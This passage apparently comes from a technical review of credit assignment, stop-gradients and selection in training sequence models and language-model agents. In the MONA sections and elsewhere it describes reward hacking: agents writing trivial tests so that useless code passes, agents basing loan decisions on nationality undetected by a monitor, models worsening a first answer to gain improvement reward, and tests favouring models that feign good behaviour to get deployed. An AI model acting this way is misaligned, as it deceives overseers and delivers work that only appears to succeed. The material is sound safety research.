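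Context swapping didn't help here. The copies began with the same readers, but their audiences drifted apart, so the best predictions in one copy became wrong in another. Swapping made no noticeable difference to how much readers changed under population-based training, and it mainly slowed learning when population-based training wasn't used.

### Choosing between saved versions

Checkpoint selection, in which developers save several versions of a model during training and keep the best one, can undo a stop-gradient too. One example is the forecaster whose announcement p makes a restaurant fill with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. Training with a stop-gradient moves its forecast from 0.9 towards 0.5, the only accurate forecast. After deployment, the version saved at 0.9 has a squared error of 0.154, while the finished version has a squared error of 0.25. Developers who compare the versions by their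 live results would keep the first one, which has the lower error because its forecasts make the outcome more predictable.

If both versions are instead compared on records from a period when the forecast was 0.5, the accurate version has the lower error, 0.25 against 0.41, and is kept. So the data used for selection matter as much as the gradient. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues' consequence-invariant training also bans choosing versions by the effects of their deployment. A/B tests in products raise the same issue.

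### Selection among language models

Three experiments from 2026 examined selection in language-model systems. They tested how selection by results affects behaviour that the score doesn't measure. This is a narrower question than the one the unit tests address, because none of the experiments let a system benefit from changing its own later inputs.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. Each began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, copies lost 500 units for each wrong answer. In another, they paid 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When a copy went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a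 new copy that used a rewritten version of a profitable copy's prompt. In a control condition, the program replaced two copies at random each round.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charge per token | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Random replacement | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though wrong answers were never penalized, because the model calculates better when it writes out its steps. At the start, the average copy lost about 209 units a round and at that rate would go bankrupt in the fifth round. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

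The copies had no memory, received no feedback and were never told how the market paid, so the result can't be due to strategic behavior. The changes under random replacement were not statistically significant, but their direction suggests that rewriting a prompt tends to make the model more thorough. If so, selection in the token market overcame that tendency.

Selecting models by an incomplete measure can also favour reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) illustrates this with developers who can detect only one type of hack and who rank trained models by observed reward minus twice the rate of detectable hacks. Among models not trained with the paper's own method, the top-ranked one hacked in 28% of its attempts.

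*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result with a different signal. An outer loop repeatedly rewrote the code of an AI research agent and kept a rewrite only if the agent's solutions scored better on hidden data. The agent saw only a public score. Over eight days the loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. On kernel engineering, a type of programming task not used for selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years hacked 39% of the time.

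The hidden score probably explains much of the difference, because a trick that raises only the public score gives an agent no advantage in selection. But the decline comes from one eight-day run, and a hidden score does not stop selection from rewarding tricks if the system's own behaviour changes the hidden data, as the recommender changes its readers.

### How strong selection is

*Scheming AIs* cautions that outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. Researchers also create an outer loop when they try several algorithms and publish the best, but the paper considers its influence weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely a model is to fake good behaviour.

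If developers choose once, picking the best of n independently trained models, a behaviour can become at most n times as common as it was among the candidates. For example, if 1% of models manipulate their users, choosing the best of five raises the chance of getting one to at most 5%. Repeated selection has a stronger effect because each round starts from the previous winners, which fits the finding that short intervals between rounds cause more failures.

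Small changes can still have large effects if they persist. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to optimize against the same flawed score: updating a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompt. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an automated judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at finding defects. Wahi notes that changes to a prompt are easier for people to read and reverse than changes to weights.

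### Testing and retraining as outer loops

Safety tests before release also select among models. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an online essay, argues that this selection can help or hurt developers. Suppose they openly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that cares only about reward accepts, and the developers can reject it. A model that behaves well because it wants to be deployed, perhaps to pursue some other goal later, refuses and passes the test. If developers can't tell such a model from a well-intentioned one, their tests may favour it. The essay adds that rewarding steps instead of outcomes doesn't reduce this selection. It offers a causal model and no experiments.

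*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later proposal by one of the researchers behind the prisoner's dilemma test, suggests using that test on language models, either by describing the game in a prompt or by training the model on it with one-step rewards. The results would be hard to interpret because the test was designed for learning algorithms. A language model might cooperate because it imitates far-sighted people in its training data, or defect because it recognizes a published test. The proposal would treat cooperation after one-step training as fairly strong evidence of a dangerous model.

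Retraining a model on its own output could create another outer loop. Developers often reward only a chatbot's latest reply, so a mistake in an earlier reply gets no reward even if a later reply scores highly for correcting it. *AI mistake seeding*, a speculative forum post, considers a model that also writes the conversations for its next round of training, with developers discarding the replies with low ratings. If the model sometimes makes small mistakes and corrects any it finds, this habit gets less reward in the first round than simply answering well. But developers keep some of the replies that contain mistakes, so the next round's conversations have more mistakes to correct, and the habit gets more reward.

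A commenter compared this to a cousin whose school graded drafts, proofreading and corrections. The cousin lost marks because his first draft had too few errors to correct, so he later added typos on purpose. For the chatbot, the argument holds only if raters score a correction highly enough compared with an answer that was right from the start, and the post reports no experiment testing this.

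## Experiments on sequence models trained on their own outputs

A language model's output affects its later inputs even without another round of training, because each word it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next ones. Since 2015, researchers have tried many ways of letting sequence models read their own output during training. Most wanted better text or video and were not thinking about tampering, but their methods differ in whether credit can pass through the model's own output.

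### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

Teacher forcing, which goes back to a 1989 paper by Ronald Williams and David Zipser, trains a model to predict each element of a sequence from the true earlier elements. For text, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of a text that already exists. Suppose the text is "The cat purrs" and the model, after reading "The", gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.3. The loss for this step is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2, and training makes "cat" more likely. The model then predicts the third word from "The cat", even though it would probably have written "The dog" itself. Its guess never becomes an input, so the guess can't affect any later loss. Training therefore gives the model no reason to choose words that make the rest of the text easier to predict.

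When a model generates text, it chooses each word based on the words it has already written, and that context may be unlike anything in its training data. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, call this mismatch exposure bias and warn that errors can accumulate quickly.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, make the warning precise with a result that Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published in 2010. It comes from imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert. Teacher forcing is equivalent to the simplest kind of imitation learning, which trains the learner only on situations that the expert got into. Let ε be the learner's average error per step in those situations. Over T steps on its own, the learner's regret, meaning its total loss beyond the expert's, satisfies

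$$T\varepsilon \;\le\; \text{regret} \;\le\; T^2\varepsilon$$

The lower bound describes a learner whose errors don't cause further errors. The upper bound grows with the square of the length because one early error can lead the learner into unfamiliar states, where it gets every remaining step wrong. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, a learner that always recovers immediately makes 0.1 errors on average. If each error makes all later steps wrong, the average is about 5, which is within the upper bound of 10.

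### Feeding in the model's own words as constants

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samy Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first popular remedy. At each step, the model reads either the true previous token or the one it just produced, chosen at random. Training starts with only true tokens, because an untrained model produces nonsense, and gradually increases the probability of using the model's own. The target is always the true next token.

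The model's outputs now affect its later inputs, but training treats each one as a constant. Samy Bengio and colleagues point out that they could have sent gradients back through the choice of token, but left this for future work. *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2017) illustrates the consequence with a model that writes "The dog barks" when the reference is "The cat purrs". At the third word, scheduled sampling makes "purrs" more likely after "The dog", but no gradient from that word passes back through the choice of "dog".

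Scheduled sampling still improved results at first. On image captions, it raised the BLEU-4 score from 28.8 to 30.6. BLEU-4 measures overlap with human-written references on a scale from 0 to 100. Scheduled sampling was also part of the winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition. Some of the gain came from adding noise to the inputs, since feeding in random words gave 29.2. When the model read only its own tokens from the beginning of training, the score fell to 11.2.

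Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, found a deeper flaw in the objective. Suppose the training texts are "cats purr" and "dogs bark", equally often. If the model always reads its own first word, that word is unrelated to the text that supplies the target, so after "cats" the target is "purr" half the time and "bark" half the time. The best strategy is to ignore the first word, which makes a quarter of the model's sentences "cats bark". If the model reads its own word only half the time, it still learns to write "bark" after "cats" 25% of the time, although no training text contains "cats bark".

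Huszár proves for sequences of two symbols that the scheduled sampling objective doesn't lead to the true distribution, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, unless the model reads only true tokens. A second problem is that the target can be wrong for what the model has already written. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", so scheduled sampling trains it to write "walk" again. *Professor Forcing* (2016) accepts Huszár's objection but notes that scheduled sampling made generated sequences more robust. Huszár guessed that the method helped because researchers had stopped training before the flaw took full effect.

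This flaw comes from the targets, not from the missing credit. A scheme could feed in the model's own words as constants and still avoid it, as long as it had a sensible target for whatever the model had written.

### Restoring credit through the model's words

Goyal and colleagues instead restored the path. Choosing the highest-scoring word is a sudden switch, so it has no useful derivative. They replaced the choice with a weighted blend of all the words in the vocabulary:

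$$\bar e = \sum_{y} e(y)\,\frac{\exp(\alpha\, s(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\alpha\, s(y'))}$$

Here e(y) is the list of numbers the network uses to represent word y, s(y) is the model's score for that word, and α controls how sharp the blend is. When α is large, the blend is almost identical to the top word, but it still changes smoothly with the parameters. The error on "purrs" now produces a gradient that makes the model less likely to write "dog".

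On German–English translation, the BLEU score was 19.1 with teacher forcing, 19.9 with scheduled sampling and up to 20.6 with a blended method. On labelling names in text, the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 53.3, 54.8 and 56.3, in the same order. These gains are modest, and the researchers tuned several settings and chose among training runs on validation data.

Ranzato and colleagues tried two ways of restoring the path. One blends the few most likely words, much as Goyal and colleagues later did. The other, called MIXER, uses the policy gradient, so it needs no derivative through the words:

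1. Train the model with teacher forcing until it writes reasonable text.
2. Let the model write the last two or three words of each sentence itself, and compare the finished sentence with the reference to get a reward.
3. Make each of those words more likely if the reward is above a predicted average, and less likely if it is below.
4. Move the switching point earlier in stages, until the model writes the whole sentence itself.

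The gradual start is necessary because a random policy almost never finds a good sentence among the huge number of possible ones. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain policy-gradient training from scratch to converge in a reasonable time.

| Task and measure | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | Blended words | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization (ROUGE-2) | 13.0 | 12.2 | 12.8 | 16.2 |
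| Translation (BLEU-4) | 17.7 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 20.7 |
| Image captions (BLEU-4) | 27.8 | 28.2 | 26.4 | 29.2 |

Blending did not help here, so restoring the derivative was not enough by itself. MIXER scored best on all three tasks, but unlike the other methods, it gives each word credit for the whole sentence and trains directly on the score used for evaluation. The choice of training score mattered a lot. A summarizer trained on ROUGE, which measures overlap with reference summaries, scored 5.8 on BLEU, compared with 8.2 for teacher forcing and 9.3 for MIXER trained on BLEU.

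MIXER also blocks a gradient path of its own. A small predictor estimates the average reward from the model's internal state. To prevent feedback loops, Ranzato and colleagues don't let the predictor's error train the rest of the network.

Later methods still let gradients pass through the model's own outputs and addressed other weaknesses. In *Differentiable Sampling with Flexible Reference Word Order for Neural Machine Translation*, Xu, Niu and Carpuat (2019) let the model learn which reference word corresponds to each generated word, so its output need not match the reference position by position. In *Alleviate Exposure Bias in Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2021) feed the network a bundle of similar words that it predicted at the previous step. Both papers report better translations or other generated text than with teacher forcing.

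### Choosing words that make later words easier

Credit that passes through the model's words can fix a mistake like "dog", but it can also reward the model for avoiding difficulty. Suppose the reference says "physician" and then "prescribed". The model has seen little text with the word "physician", so after reading it, it gives "prescribed" a probability of only 0.2. After the more familiar "doctor" it gives "prescribed" 0.8. Let p be the probability that the model writes "physician", and assume that it otherwise writes "doctor". If the model reads its own word, the expected loss over the two steps is

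$$-\ln p \;-\; p\,\ln 0.2 \;-\; (1-p)\,\ln 0.8$$

If training treats the word as a constant, only the first term affects the choice between "physician" and "doctor", and p moves towards 1. If credit passes through the word, the derivative is −1/p + ln 4, which is zero at p = 0.72. The model then writes "doctor" 28% of the time because this makes the next word easier to predict, even though the reference never uses "doctor".

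This resembles the forecaster who fills a restaurant to make the outcome more certain. Here the harm is slight, and some readers would prefer "doctor". The incentive exists only if the model is worse at continuing from one word than from the other. If further training taught it to predict "prescribed" equally well after both, the last two terms would no longer depend on p, and the model would go back to writing "physician". In a real model, though, some contexts are always harder to continue from than others.

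### How much errors compound

Researchers proposed all these remedies on the assumption that exposure bias was serious. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, tested that assumption by letting a model trained with teacher forcing continue either real text or its own. If exposure bias does much damage, the model should write much better after real text, and the difference should grow as the text it continues gets longer.

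On several automatic measures of quality and diversity, continuations of real text scored between 0.998 and 1.010 times as high as continuations of the model's own text, with no clear increase up to 100 words. In an artificial test, one trained model supplied the "true" text, so the exact probability of every next word could be calculated. The tested model's error was at most 2.7% larger after its own text than after the "true" text, again with no upward trend.

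*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, an earlier version of the paper, also reports ratings from online workers, who scored the continuations from 0 to 5. Continuations of real text were rated about 1% higher for quality and about 3% higher for consistency with the context than continuations of the model's own text. The 3% figure probably overstates the problem, because a reader may find a passage less consistent if the text before it is worse.

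The measures could detect large damage. When the model continued from 60 shuffled words of real text, the quality score was about 10% worse. But the effect faded as the model kept writing, which He and colleagues call self-recovery. They argue that a model's own text is usually close enough to its training data for the model to handle it.

They also question whether teacher forcing is biased at all. Its loss is lowest when the model's own samples have the same distribution as the training text. A model that reached this minimum would never meet an unfamiliar context in its own writing, so exposure bias comes only from the model's remaining errors. However, their tests measure little of overall quality, and they note that a model that ignored all earlier words would pass them. One model trained without teacher forcing did better on its own text than on real text, yet it wrote worse than an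 ordinary model.

Arora and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and had it continue each text to a length of up to 512 tokens. As the expert, they used a version of GPT-2 with extra training on the same kind of text, and they measured errors against it. Accumulated error grew faster than the length of the text, at a rate they describe as nearly quadratic, but it stayed far below the upper bound and was at most roughly 1.7 times the lower bound.

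The excess error, beyond what would occur if errors didn't compound, depended heavily on how the model picked its tokens. It was 61% when the model always chose the most likely token, 39% when it sampled from its probabilities, and 25% when it sampled with extra randomness. When it always chose the most likely token, the model kept repeating one sentence about a broken blockade. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, is based on the average loss on real text and would not have revealed this problem. It correlated almost perfectly with the error per step but only weakly (0.40) with the accumulated error.

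The studies differ in ways that explain some of the disagreement. Most of He and colleagues' results come from ordinary sampling and at most 100 words of earlier text, while Arora and colleagues studied texts several times longer. Always choosing the most likely token produces unusual text even from a good model, so the excess error in that setting isn't due to teacher forcing alone. The expert model was also trained with teacher forcing and may be inaccurate on strange text. So a model can usually recover from its errors in short sampled texts, but errors probably build up over long ones. Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards, and neither measured whether larger models recover better.

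### On-policy distillation

Newer methods deal with both the mismatch and the faulty targets of scheduled sampling. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own text and a stronger teacher model grades each token in the context that the student created. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report by an AI company, gives each token the reward

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

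The reward is negative when the student assigns its token a higher probability than the teacher does. Its average is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. In 2015 Huszár argued that this measure, applied to whole texts, was the right one for producing natural-looking text. But he considered it impractical because nobody could calculate the probability of a sentence under the true distribution. A teacher model makes the measure practical by providing probabilities for any text the student generates.

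The report trains the student with a policy gradient and a discount factor of zero, so each token gets credit only for its own reward. The company says it chose zero for simplicity. It considers higher values more mathematically correct but found that they did not improve performance. The student's own text is its input, as in scheduled sampling, and no credit passes back through that text.

In one example from the report, a question about ice cubes in a frying pan has the answer 0 because the ice melts, but the student treats it as plain arithmetic and gets a wrong number. The teacher's grades penalize the tokens that begin the misleading steps, but not the wrong final answer, because it follows predictably from what the student had already written. Outcome-based training would have penalized the wrong answer and left the algorithm to determine which steps caused it.

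The teacher's grades work like approval, since a good teacher already avoids steps that lead nowhere. The method also resembles Evan Hubinger's idea of training an agent to imitate its overseer, which Richard Ngo doubted could compete. The company quotes figures from the developers of the Qwen3 models, in which a student trained this way reached 74.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems after 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning on final answers. In the company's own experiments, a student improved from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps, at an estimated ninth to thirtieth of the cost of training on more of the teacher's own text.

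These results only partly answer Ngo, because they require a teacher that already has the skill. They don't show that the method can produce a model better than its teacher.

A small example shows what the discount factor changes. Suppose a teacher begins half its proofs by induction and half by contradiction. The student can finish a proof by contradiction exactly as the teacher would, but its proofs by induction go wrong, adding a total divergence of 2 over the later tokens.

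| Credit for each token | How often the student chooses induction | Total divergence from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 50% | 1.0 |
| All later rewards too | 12% | 0.57 |

Full credit gives the lower total divergence, and avoiding proofs it can't finish may be wise for the student. But the student lowers the total by steering towards text on which it already agrees with the teacher. The same incentive could favour repetitive text, which both models predict easily. If the student can match the teacher everywhere, both kinds of credit lead to the same result, because the divergence is then zero at every step.

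The company calls the reward "unhackable", since a low divergence always means the teacher would probably have behaved the same way. This protects against flaws in a separate reward function but not against flaws in the teacher. A teacher that cheats on tests would train its student to cheat on them.

In a 2026 write-up, Fu, Huang and colleagues report that the developers of several large language models, including Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, have adopted on-policy distillation or close variants. They ask what objective such training optimizes once rewards for single tokens replace the divergence over the whole text. The method may be weakest on long texts. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of a later paper on the method's failures, reports that estimating the reward one token at a time is surprisingly brittle over long horizons. That would fit the example above, where the student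 matched the teacher's choice of proof but couldn't finish half of the proofs.

### Self Forcing for video

Video models have the same problem with frames. Many of them generate a video in chunks. Each chunk starts as random noise, which the model removes in several steps, using the earlier chunks as context. A slight colour error in one chunk can carry over into the next and grow.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self Forcing*, train a video model on chunks that it generated itself instead of on real ones. They compute the loss on the whole video rather than on single frames. They report that their model generates video in real time on a single graphics processor, with a delay of less than a second, and that its quality matches or exceeds that of much slower models.

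Although a video consists of continuous numbers, so that gradients could pass through earlier chunks, the method blocks most of them. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) writes the generation of chunk i as

$$\hat x_i = G_\theta\big(z_i;\ \text{sg}(C_{<i}),\ c\big)$$

where z is the initial noise, c is the text description of the video, C is the stored information about all earlier chunks, and sg is a stop-gradient. An early chunk still influences the later ones, but training gives it no credit for what they became as a result. The purpose is to keep training manageable, since the software would otherwise have to keep the calculations for the entire video. *Solaris* (2026), a model that simulates the game Minecraft for several players, describes another shortcut from the original method. Each training step picks a noise level at random, stops removing noise from every frame at that level, and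 applies the loss to the model's estimate of the finished frames.

The block is only partial, because the loss compares the whole generated video with the kind of video the model should produce. The first chunk still gets a gradient for how well it fits with the later chunks that were generated, but not for its influence on what those chunks contain.

*Connected Self Forcing* (October 2026) argues for going beyond such "local learning". *Trajectory Forcing* (November 2026) notes that colour shifts and blurring appear even in models trained on their own chunks, so the mismatch between training and use can't be the only cause. It also reports that teacher forcing is still the standard training stage in current systems of this kind.

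### Credit through hidden states

Teacher forcing blocks gradients through a language model's outputs but not through its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each position in a text. Later positions can use the hidden states from earlier ones, so the loss on a later token also trains how the model computes those earlier states.

Suppose the text is "37 + 48 = 85". After "48", the next token is "=", which is easy to predict, so the network could use spare capacity at that position to start computing the sum. That would help it predict "85" one token later. Wu, Morris and Levine call this pre-caching in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024). They also describe another possible explanation for apparent planning, called breadcrumbs, in which the features that best predict the current token also happen to be useful later, so the network needs no deliberate preparation.

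To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they trained models with a stop-gradient between positions. Each hidden state was optimized only for the prediction at its own position, although later positions could still read it. If pre-caching mattered, these models should predict text noticeably worse. For small models such as GPT-2, they found much less pre-caching in ordinary text than in an artificial task that a model can complete only by preparing in advance. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation at that size. But pre-caching became more important as models grew, and was no longer negligible in larger ones.

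Teacher forcing gives a model no incentive to change the text, even if it prepares for later words by pre-caching, because the tokens it reads during training are fixed. In use, the model chooses the words and can still prepare for later ones.

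## Experiments on language models in two-step tasks

In reinforcement learning, a language model can write something in one step and rely on it in the next. *MONA* tested whether this leads to reward hacking, and whether blocking credit between the steps prevents it. The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two tasks of two steps each. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards, but ordinary training credited the first output with the rewards for both steps, while MONA credited it only with the reward for the first step.

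In these tasks, the reward for the first step serves as the overseer's forecast, because it scores something that matters only for the rest of the task.

### Code graded by the model's own tests

In the first task, the model read a programming problem and wrote ten test cases, each pairing an input with its expected output. Another model, kept frozen during training, rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. In the second step, the model being trained wrote code to solve the problem. Its reward was the fraction of its own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The researchers used a separate set of good tests to measure how well the code worked. The task represents work such as complex software development, where people may rely on an agent to help define what counts as success.

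If the problem is to sort a list, the model can write the same test ten times, using a list that is already in order. All ten tests are valid and correct, so they get the same rating as ten varied tests. Code that returns its input unchanged passes them all. A real sorting function would also pass, but writing "sorted(A)" instead of "A" takes eight more characters, which lowers the reward by 0.016. On harder problems, trivial tests have a larger advantage because they also raise the pass rate. Ordinary training passes this gain back to the step where the model wrote the tests, and gives the code's reward ten times the weight of the test rating.

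Ordinary training produced this hack. After 300 to 400 training steps, the agent's tests were already narrower than those of the agent trained with MONA. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of each word in a text, they contained only single words or an empty string, while the MONA agent's tests included whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times, and later its code returned a constant. Over ten random seeds for each method, ordinary training earned more reward during training than MONA but did worse on the held-out tests.

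Both agents tried the hack during training, so a failure to find it can't explain MONA's result. But MONA didn't reward varied tests, because the rating didn't account for coverage. Its tests probably stayed varied because the model already tended to write them that way and training didn't discourage this.

### Loan decisions under a monitor

The second task tests whether an agent can appear to follow the right procedure while using information it is supposed to ignore. The model read a loan application and summarized the facts that mattered for the decision. It then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. A frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash monitored the summary for any mention of the applicant's nationality, even an indirect one, and imposed a penalty of up to 1. The decision earned a reward of 1 if it matched the label in the data and −1 if it didn't.

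The researchers generated the data so that nationality would be useful. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped a random 30% of the labels. Finally, they made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected applicant English, so cash flow agrees with the label 70% of the time and nationality always does.

To find out what an agent relied on, the researchers swapped the nationality in each application and left the rest of the text and the label unchanged. The table gives the average reward an agent would earn by relying on only one fact.

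| Basis for the decision | Original applications | Nationality swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Nationality | 1 | −1 |

Over five seeds, the ordinary agent's reward rose above 0.4, which should be impossible without using nationality, while the MONA agent's reached roughly 0.4. After the swap, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly changed. The ordinary agent's decisions therefore depended on nationality, yet the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 for both agents.

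In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The result was almost the same, and the ordinary agent still didn't mention nationality openly. They think the model was already reluctant to mention it, probably because of earlier safety training. So the experiment doesn't show that the penalty taught the model to hide what it was doing, only that a monitor can fail to detect a factor that the decision depends on.

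### Approval from a frozen model

MONA's protection holds only if the approval for a step does not depend on what happens after it. The researchers tested this condition by breaking it in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen model, which decided on the loan, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

This seems like a sensible way to measure how useful a summary is, because nobody has to forecast anything. It also prevents the agent from coordinating with its later self, since the model that makes the decision is frozen. But the hack came back, and swapping the nationalities showed that the decisions again depended on nationality.

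The frozen model didn't have to learn anything for this to work, because some summaries already made it more likely to accept and others more likely to reject. The agent could see each applicant's nationality when it wrote the summary, and training reinforced the summaries that led the frozen model to the rewarded decision.

Suppose a Welsh and an English applicant both have income above their expenses, and the label is "accept" for the Welsh applicant and "reject" for the English one. If the agent summarizes both neutrally, the frozen model accepts both, and the summaries receive rewards of 1 and −1. If the agent writes the English applicant's summary so that the frozen model rejects them, both summaries receive 1. A rater who scores the summaries without seeing the decisions has no reason to prefer this over neutral summaries.

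Freezing the second step therefore doesn't block the path. The frozen model becomes part of the environment, and the agent gets credit for how it affects that model. The same objection applies to some common ways of scoring intermediate steps. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) notes that developers have used labels from rollouts to train models that score reasoning steps. In a rollout, developers let a model continue from a given step and see how it ends. *MONA* rules out approval based on such rollouts.

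A separate check suggests that the ordinary agent's hack began in the same way. *MONA* gave the agent's summaries to a frozen model and compared the two models' rewards. Early in training the rewards were close, so the summaries worked even on a model that had not adapted to them. Later the agent earned considerably more, because its second step had learned to make better use of its summaries. By then the hack required both steps to work together, which is what *MONA* means by a multi-step hack.

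### Limits of the two experiments

Both tasks have only two steps, so they don't show how well MONA would work for a language model over a long task. *MONA* tested longer horizons only in the Camera Dropbox gridworld.

The coding model also had an artificial starting point. Its prompt described it as a bad programmer and asked for an incorrect solution, because developers had already trained Gemini heavily on similar problems and it had little left to learn. *MONA* reports that without this prompt, the model still learned the hack under ordinary training, while under MONA it avoided the hack but didn't improve. The researchers believe the prompt subtly affected what the model tried during training. In early versions of the task, the model rarely tried to hack at all, and both methods produced honest behaviour. The experiments therefore show how each kind of credit affects a model once it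 tries a hack, but not how often models would try one in ordinary training.

The coding task also allows a hack that needs only one step, which MONA doesn't discourage. In the second step, the model can write code that checks for each test input and returns the expected output. The researchers saw this in some runs, but in the final version the penalty for long code outweighed the benefit. They argue that such hacks are easier to detect if developers keep each step small enough to evaluate.

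A third experiment, in which two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The winner of each auction earned the difference between its private limit and the price, and each agent was guaranteed to have the higher limit in half the auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA, which trained on one auction at a time, to teach them to bid up to their limits. Under ordinary training, the agents sometimes tried to coordinate and earned more when they did, but they eventually settled on bidding up to their limits too. Since ordinary training didn't produce a stable hack, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents one.

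*MONA* advises against using the method on the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and the method might reduce performance. It makes an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. It also advises against full-horizon reinforcement learning with a reward that acts as a monitor, unless developers accept hidden reasoning. The loan task supports this advice only in part, because the accidental run suggests that the hidden use of nationality would have appeared even without a penalty, so removing the monitor from training might not have prevented it.

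### What limited credit costs in agent tasks

Little research since then has examined whether limited credit makes language-model agents safer. The only direct follow-up to MONA appears to be Heath's gridworld study, which didn't use language models. Other studies have varied how far credit travels in language-model agents, but mainly to improve performance.

In one of these, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025, *Kevin*) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write fast programs for graphics processors. The model wrote a program and revised it over several turns, using feedback on how it performed. A program that gave wrong results scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a reference program. Suppose the first attempt fails, the second is correct and runs at half the reference speed, and the third is correct and runs at 1.2 times the reference speed. The table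 shows three ways to assign credit.

| Credit for each turn | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own score only | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Its own and later scores, discounted by 0.4 per turn | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| The best score of the run | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Baronio and colleagues rejected the first method because it didn't reward weak early attempts that led to fast programs later. They rejected the third because it ignored what each turn contributed. They used the second in the final training run. Under that method, a score three turns later counts for only 6.4% of its value, so even a successful multi-turn method can give distant scores little weight.

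They also compared this model with one trained on single attempts. With eight turns and 16 parallel attempts per task, each model solved 82% of the tasks, but the average speed was 1.10 times the reference for the multi-turn model and 0.85 times for the single-turn one. This difference doesn't isolate how much blocking credit reduces performance, because the single-turn model also never practised revising.

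In other experiments, the effect of discounting depended on the task. *GEM* (2025) trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50, with a hint after each guess. With a smaller discount factor, the model used fewer turns, close to the best possible average of about 5.6. In *ProCredit* (2026), which credits agents for measured progress towards completing a task, reducing the credit for early turns made performance worse. These results are compatible because discounting rewards finishing quickly but can undervalue early work that later turns depend on.

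One coding experiment produced a simple multi-step hack by rewarding improvement. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025), a model answers a problem and then revises its answer. With scores r₁ and r₂, the total reward is

$$(r_2-r_1)+\gamma r_1$$

Here γ is the weight on the first answer, not on later rewards. When γ was 0, training often made the first answer worse so that the revision would look like a larger improvement. For example, scores of 0.6 and 0.8 earn only 0.2, while scores of 0 and 0.8 earn 0.8. The paper uses γ = 0.5 to balance the quality of the two answers. Under its formula, the first pair then earns 0.5 and the second still earns 0.8, so the incentive is weaker but still present. If each answer were credited only with its own score, the model would gain nothing by making the first one worse.

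### Rewarding steps and rewarding outcomes

Many developers now score the individual steps of an agent's work, but this isn't equivalent to MONA, which also stops credit for later results from reaching earlier steps. In *MONA*'s experiments, the ordinary agents received a reward for the first step and still learned the hack, because the first step also got credit for the second step's reward. Rewarding individual steps without blocking this credit can teach an agent to choose steps that look good and also lead to a high-scoring outcome, which may be a hack.

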